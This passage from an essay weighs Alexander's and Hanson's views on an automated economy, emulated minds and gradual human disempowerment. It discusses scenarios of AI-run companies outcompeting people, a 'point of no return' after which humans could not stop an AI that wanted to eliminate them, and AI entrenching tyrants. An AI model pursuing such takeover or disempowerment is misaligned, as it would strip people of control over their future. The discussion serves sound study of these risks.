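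The paper's most important addition is its account of the state, which Alexander treats mainly as a regulator that companies outwit. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and the paper predicts the same for governments that live on tax revenue from AI. Automated police would also be less likely than human officers to refuse an order. Redistribution would replace people's lost wages, but it would leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Such governments don't inevitably become less responsive, though. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

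*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post, accepts that wages would disappear but argues that humans would still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies should push their pay down to the cost of computing, as it does for Hanson's ems, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax them. The post therefore expects wealth to concentrate among a few people, but doesn't expect everyone to lose power. It also asks why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would compete until they lost control, when truthful AI advisers could warn them.

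Kulveit replied under the post that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from medieval customs collectors who raised money the king could spend. It still collects in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the money is used. Another commenter pointed out that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Parliament's supporters beheaded one and overthrew another. That is a fair correction about how the change happened, but the example still shows that someone can keep a title after losing the control that came with it.

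The argument about AI wages also has a gap, because it applies only to AI systems that compete as workers. An automated company with a patent or a large network of users can earn more than its running costs and invest the difference, which is how an ascended corporation would grow. The post's author would want a human to own any such company unless there were strong evidence that its AI was deeply aligned.

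A legal paper, *How to Count AIs* (2026), relies on taxes and elections to keep AI-run corporations, which it calls A-corps, in check. It suggests that taxing AI may discourage work less than taxing people does, because an AI may have no clear sense of leisure. Humans would also keep the power to vote and regulate. This is a reasonable answer if governments keep listening to voters, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is more pessimistic and treats their scenario as the default even if every AI system faithfully serves its user.

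*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. People who were losing their incomes might well interrupt it. Even a large loss of power need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, a country could hand most of its decisions to AI without being permanently disempowered, provided it could still change the system's goals or take the decisions back.

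### Alexander's later view of human shareholders

Alexander has since returned to the question of who would own an automated economy in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to an essay that predicted today's owners of capital would stay rich forever once AI did all the work. He argues that AI might kill everyone, or change the world so much that property lost its meaning. He also finds it "pretty likely" that governments would tax large fortunes until wealth evened out.

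By January 2026 Alexander was more dismissive of the fear that a few rich people would own everything. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls that outcome a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and limitless plenty. He supports this in *Open Thread 415* by calculating that if the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in shares becomes $2.5 million. He adds that people with no shares could stay as well off as they are now if charities and governments redistributed 1% of all wealth, because 1% of an economy a hundred times larger is as much as the whole economy today. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

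The calculation is reassuring only if money keeps its buying power. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, 1% might buy far less food and housing than today's economy provides. The human owners would also have to keep their property. *dos capital* says that forecasts of this kind assume humans will remain the main holders of capital and others will respect their claims, however large those claims become. *on owning galaxies* rejects the idea that property rights would survive such a change and names "perhaps Scott Alexander" among those who believe it, although Alexander had raised the same doubt himself.

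*My AI Opinions* also describes how people could lose control while the economy kept running. Alexander defines a "point of no return" after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. This could happen, for example, if AI controlled so much of government and the economy that people couldn't coordinate to change course. His median guess is that the point of no return comes within ten years of AI that can do most knowledge work. Companies could keep paying dividends to human shareholders well after that.

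## Whether such a future would be an acceptable successor

Hanson expects many readers of *The Age of Em* to dislike the world he forecasts. In a passage Alexander quotes on Slate Star Codex, Hanson asks them to look at it first as a typical resident would: "See what they enjoy and what fills them with pride". He thinks em lives may differ from ours about as much as ours differ from farmers' lives, or farmers' lives from foragers'. Few people today would call their own era a catastrophe just because a forager would have hated it, which is a reason to hesitate before calling the em era one. Hanson concedes that readers who reject the em future may be staying true to their core values, but he wants them to hear the ems' criticisms first.

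### Approving of the future in advance

Alexander first criticizes people who reason that, since their traditionalist ancestors would have been wrong to disapprove of racial equality and secularism, whatever people come to value next will also be an improvement. He finds this reasoning infuriating and thinks they have only imagined futures slightly more progressive than the present. He recalls a science-fiction story with starships, aliens and plenty for everyone, in which rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining it. Anyone who approved of all future values would have to approve of that society's values too.

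Alexander credits Hanson with describing values that upset modern readers, but is less sure that Hanson deserves credit for not being upset himself. Ems would have plenty to eat, little crime and full employment. The characters in *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a drugged and contented society, have all of these too, but people care about more than material security.

Alexander admits that his own values are "provincial and arbitrary", and asks whether he may defend them whatever the consequences, simply because they are his. Doing so would be consistent, since nobody has to prove that a value is universal before acting on it. But anyone can defend their values on the same grounds, including the ancestors who would have defended slavery. This reasoning explains why Alexander would resist the em economy, but it gives an em no reason to agree with him.

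He also concedes that utilitarians, who judge a society by how much happiness it contains, would have little to complain about in the em era if employers select people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that such reasoning could lead utilitarians at AI companies to risk human extinction to create the cosmos filled with blissful AIs that they imagine. Alexander's concession doesn't go that far, because in Hanson's scenario no human has to die for the ems to be happy.

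### What an edited em would lack

The worst case in Alexander's review is an em whose employer has edited it until it never wants to think about anything except its task. He isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious, because "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". Here he treats three questions as one: whether the ems have experiences at all, whether those experiences are good, and whether their lives contain what people value.

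If an ordinary em is conscious, which is uncertain, the loss of its sex drive and daydreams is poor evidence that it has stopped being conscious. A surgeon absorbed in a difficult operation may have no stray thoughts for an hour, yet she is conscious throughout. Heavier editing might end consciousness. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an extreme case, due to Nick Bostrom, in which digital minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete. That could happen only if a mind can do the same work without consciousness, and nobody knows whether it can.

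Whether ems are conscious matters a great deal morally, even if it makes no difference to output. Alexander treats an economy of heavily edited ems as nearly equivalent to one without human-like minds, but if the ems are conscious, their economy contains trillions of beings that can suffer or enjoy their lives.

Assadi lists both more joy in their work and more fear of underperforming as traits that competition might favour in digital workers. If frightened ems made slightly fewer mistakes than happy ones, employers would copy the frightened ones. Alexander's best case is that employers use wireheading generously. He compares this to a lesser version of converting the universe to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

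Even if the ems were conscious and blissful, Alexander could object that they had no love, curiosity or friendship. The comparison with *Brave New World* supports this objection better than his doubts about consciousness do. The objection concerns what is worth having in a life, so no discovery about em brains could refute it, though a utilitarian who counts only happiness would disagree with it.

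These distinctions also help with a tension in the review. Alexander calls the Ascended Economy a dystopia, but near the end he writes that "with a certain amount of horror-suppressing" one could regard it as "morally neutral", since its workers would be either unconscious or stably wireheaded. Humans might live alongside it in "weird Amish-style enclaves", supported by their investments. He rates this only slightly worse than a future with human-friendly AI.

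The two verdicts are compatible if the economy is a dystopia when it replaces people and neutral when it leaves them alone. But even then, it is neutral only if its workers are unconscious. Workers in constant bliss would count in its favour, and workers driven by fear would make it a moral disaster. Even an economy of unconscious workers could be a great loss. Assadi points out that a future can count as an existential catastrophe without being worse than nothing, if it falls drastically short of what was possible. A galaxy of pointless factories with a few comfortable enclaves might fit that description.

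### Forager values and the hard-working psychiatrist

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Alexander was judging ems by forager values, which prize leisure and personal freedom, rather than farmer values, which prize work, duty and self-control. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz reports a discussion in which one speaker says that growing wealth has brought people partway back to forager values. According to the speaker, people still behave like farmers at work, where they accept hierarchy and obedience, but like foragers at home, where they prefer democracy, travel and art.

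According to Hanson, Alexander dislikes civilisation's movement away from forager ways and doesn't think that larger numbers, greater comfort and longer lives make up for it. He accuses Alexander of being unable to see people who focus on their work as conscious or morally valuable. Hanson finds this ironic because Alexander seems to have very little leisure, and he thinks employers in an em economy would want many copies of Alexander "pretty much just as he is".

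This is a good answer to anyone who pities ems only because they work long hours. Many people admire workaholics, and a life spent mostly on work can be a good one. But Alexander's complaint was about workers who can't think of anything beyond the task in front of them. He writes essays outside his job as a psychiatrist, and an employer who needed only a psychiatrist might edit out whatever makes him write them. Hanson replies that this kind of editing would make workers less productive, but he limits that forecast to the early em era. For the longer run, he agrees that it is "quite reasonable to worry about what we will lose".

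Tracing Alexander's values to foragers doesn't show that those values are mistaken. Farmer values also grew out of particular circumstances, and Alexander had already admitted that his own were provincial.

### What Alexander would ask of a successor

Alexander later set out what would make him willing to hand over the future to AIs in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on Astral Codex Ten. It opens with a report that Google cofounder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Alexander can imagine taking either side. In his optimistic story, AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams settle the galaxy, make art and squabble about politics. Humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer sexbots to real relationships. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He cites the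 Ascended Economy as a less extreme version of the pessimistic story.

Alexander would want a successor to be conscious, because erasing consciousness from the universe might be a total loss. He would want it to consist of distinct individuals. He is unsure whether many copies of one AI model working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind. He would also want it to have art, philosophy and curiosity. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics, but it might have no use for music, which may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

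Finally, a successor should not replace humanity by force. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. Even if the aliens are conscious, individual and more advanced than humans, he thinks people would be right to fight them, because people have basic rights to life, liberty and property.

Alexander doesn't expect people to avoid the problem by merging with AI. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

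Ems in Hanson's early era would do fairly well by these criteria. They would be conscious if emulation preserves consciousness. They fall in love and feel curiosity, and Hanson expects them to leave human property alone. They do worst on individuality, since most would be copies of about a thousand people. Heavily edited ems would lack curiosity and art, and might not be conscious either. By Alexander's later standard, the em economy might begin as an acceptable successor and stop being one as ems were edited more heavily.

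His condition about force also does not cover economic displacement. If AI-run companies outbid people for necessities, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, humanity could disappear without anyone attacking it or taking its property.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) objects to a more recent Alexander essay about handing over control. Alexander wrote there that if there were a superintelligence with godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should just tell it, "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." A truly benevolent AI might protect provincial values, though this sounds far from defending them at any cost. Alexander had already argued in 2024 that making a successor to be proud of takes the same work as making one that people could trust to decide humanity's fate, and he didn't expect either to appear by default.

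### Whether human descendants would be any closer to us

Hanson doubts that AI deserves special suspicion. He argued in 2023 that our descendants were never going to be "aligned" with us, even without AI. Human cultures are very flexible and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Biological descendants could therefore soon have very different values from ours and more power than we do.

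In the Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson adds that AIs are our descendants too. He defines "genes" as whatever parts of us shape our behaviour and that of our descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs tendencies towards laughter, love, art, law and liberty, and those AIs will pass them on to the AIs they help build. He considers hostility to AI an evolutionary mistake because natural selection favours instincts to side with one's descendants, even very different ones.

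Natural selection explains which instincts spread, but not what people should want. People who use contraception, for example, are not making a moral error. Hanson's definition also helps least in the case that worries Alexander most, in which an employer edits love and curiosity out of a worker. The worker no longer passes on those "genes", so by Hanson's own account it is less of a descendant.

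Hanson compares AIs to people who leave Earth and settle in space. He says it would be silly to forbid anyone to leave because space people might one day dominate Earth. But he allows that some hostility might make sense for those who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space. Parents of biological children could make the same argument about a world full of AI.

Whether AIs would inherit human values is also in dispute. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises the opposing argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from how it was trained. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, agrees that Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs trained to fit into the human economy would have human-like values. He also thinks Hanson takes for granted that laws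 would still protect people once AIs held most of the hard power.

Carlsmith finds the claim about human descendants more interesting. If Hanson is right, human values would drift even without AI until our descendants built a world that was worthless to us. Carlsmith thinks that, if we care about the future having value, this is a reason to seek more control over how human values change too, while worrying no less about AI.

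Hanson suggests that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If we carelessly created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad that we hadn't prevented this. He proposes asking whether the Greeks would, after reflection, be glad of how our values turned out. Someone might persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, and he would then welcome its abolition. But Hanson denies that reasoning drove most changes in values, so he can't assume that the Greeks would come to approve of ours.

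This also weakens Hanson's request that readers listen to the ems. An em's contentment is weak evidence that its world is good, because employers chose to copy the ems who were content. Its arguments could be better evidence. If ems could explain why we were wrong to care so much about leisure, and we came to agree, they would have done for us what Carlsmith imagines someone doing for Aristotle.

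Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling the values of future people. He thinks any attempt should leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection, instead of fixing today's opinions in place.

### Hanson's own fear of drift

Hanson has since come to see value drift as a danger, but he measures it differently. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he worries that societies are changing their norms rapidly, and mostly not for good reasons. By maladaptive he means bad at surviving and spreading. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* compares this to biology, where harmful mutations accumulate. Without much variety among cultures or much selection between them, harmful changes build up in the same way, and a culture becomes worse at getting whatever it values. In October 2026 Hanson warned that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless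 they find ways to adapt other than "mass death and fragmentation".

Hanson's standard is what helps a lineage or culture last and grow. In *On Evolved Values*, he argues that evolved descendants should value having more descendants, whether biological or artificial. Faggella used the same standard to title an interview with him about what would make a worthy successor to humanity, *Robin Hanson - A Successor Must be Adaptive*.

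Alexander fears that competition will strip away what people value, while Hanson fears that too little competition will let their culture decay. The constant selection among workers in an em economy could solve the problem of cultural decay but worsen the loss that Alexander fears. Hanson is now slightly more hopeful about cultural drift, provided ems or human-level AI arrive before the present civilisation falls.

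He has provincial attachments of his own. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him saying that his culture's food, songs and stories bring tears to his eyes, but that he now sees it as broken and can't stay loyal to its key norms. Alexander would stay loyal to his own values even after admitting that they were arbitrary.

A culture that dies out can't achieve anything else it wants, so everyone has some reason to care about adaptiveness. But adaptiveness is a poor test of whether a successor is worth having. The mining robots and steel mills in the earlier example, which grew by a fifth every generation, would pass easily. Carlsmith understands Hanson to expect that even unrestrained competition would produce a complex and varied world, with some legacies from ours, but asks whether a diverse ecosystem of different office supplies would be much better than a universe of paperclips.

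### Whether anyone could choose

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, since competition has also produced much that is good in the present world. But Assadi sees no reason to expect that what competes well and what is good will always coincide.

The spread of farming shows that a way of life can win out even when it leaves people worse off. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming. This complicates Hanson's comparison between eras, because a forager who disliked farming would have had good reasons. Many people now live better than those foragers did, but that took thousands of years and doesn't guarantee that the next change will turn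 out well.

Assadi identifies three things that could let people choose instead. A world government could ban harmful practices that bring a competitive advantage. Many powers could agree to restrain themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability has a lower bound:

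P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who assigned 70% to each of the three probabilities on the right would have to give an evolutionary future at least a 34% chance, assuming neither extinction nor an AI takeover came first.

In an em economy, a world government could ban employer-controlled reward switches everywhere, but it might also become a permanent tyranny. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that totalitarian rulers with no outside rivals could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind. AI could help them stay in power, because AI systems needn't age or die, and their operators could reset them if their goals drifted. Assadi thinks agreement among many states may be more promising than world government. Such an agreement would have to hold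 even when any one state could get ahead by making copies of a more heavily edited worker.
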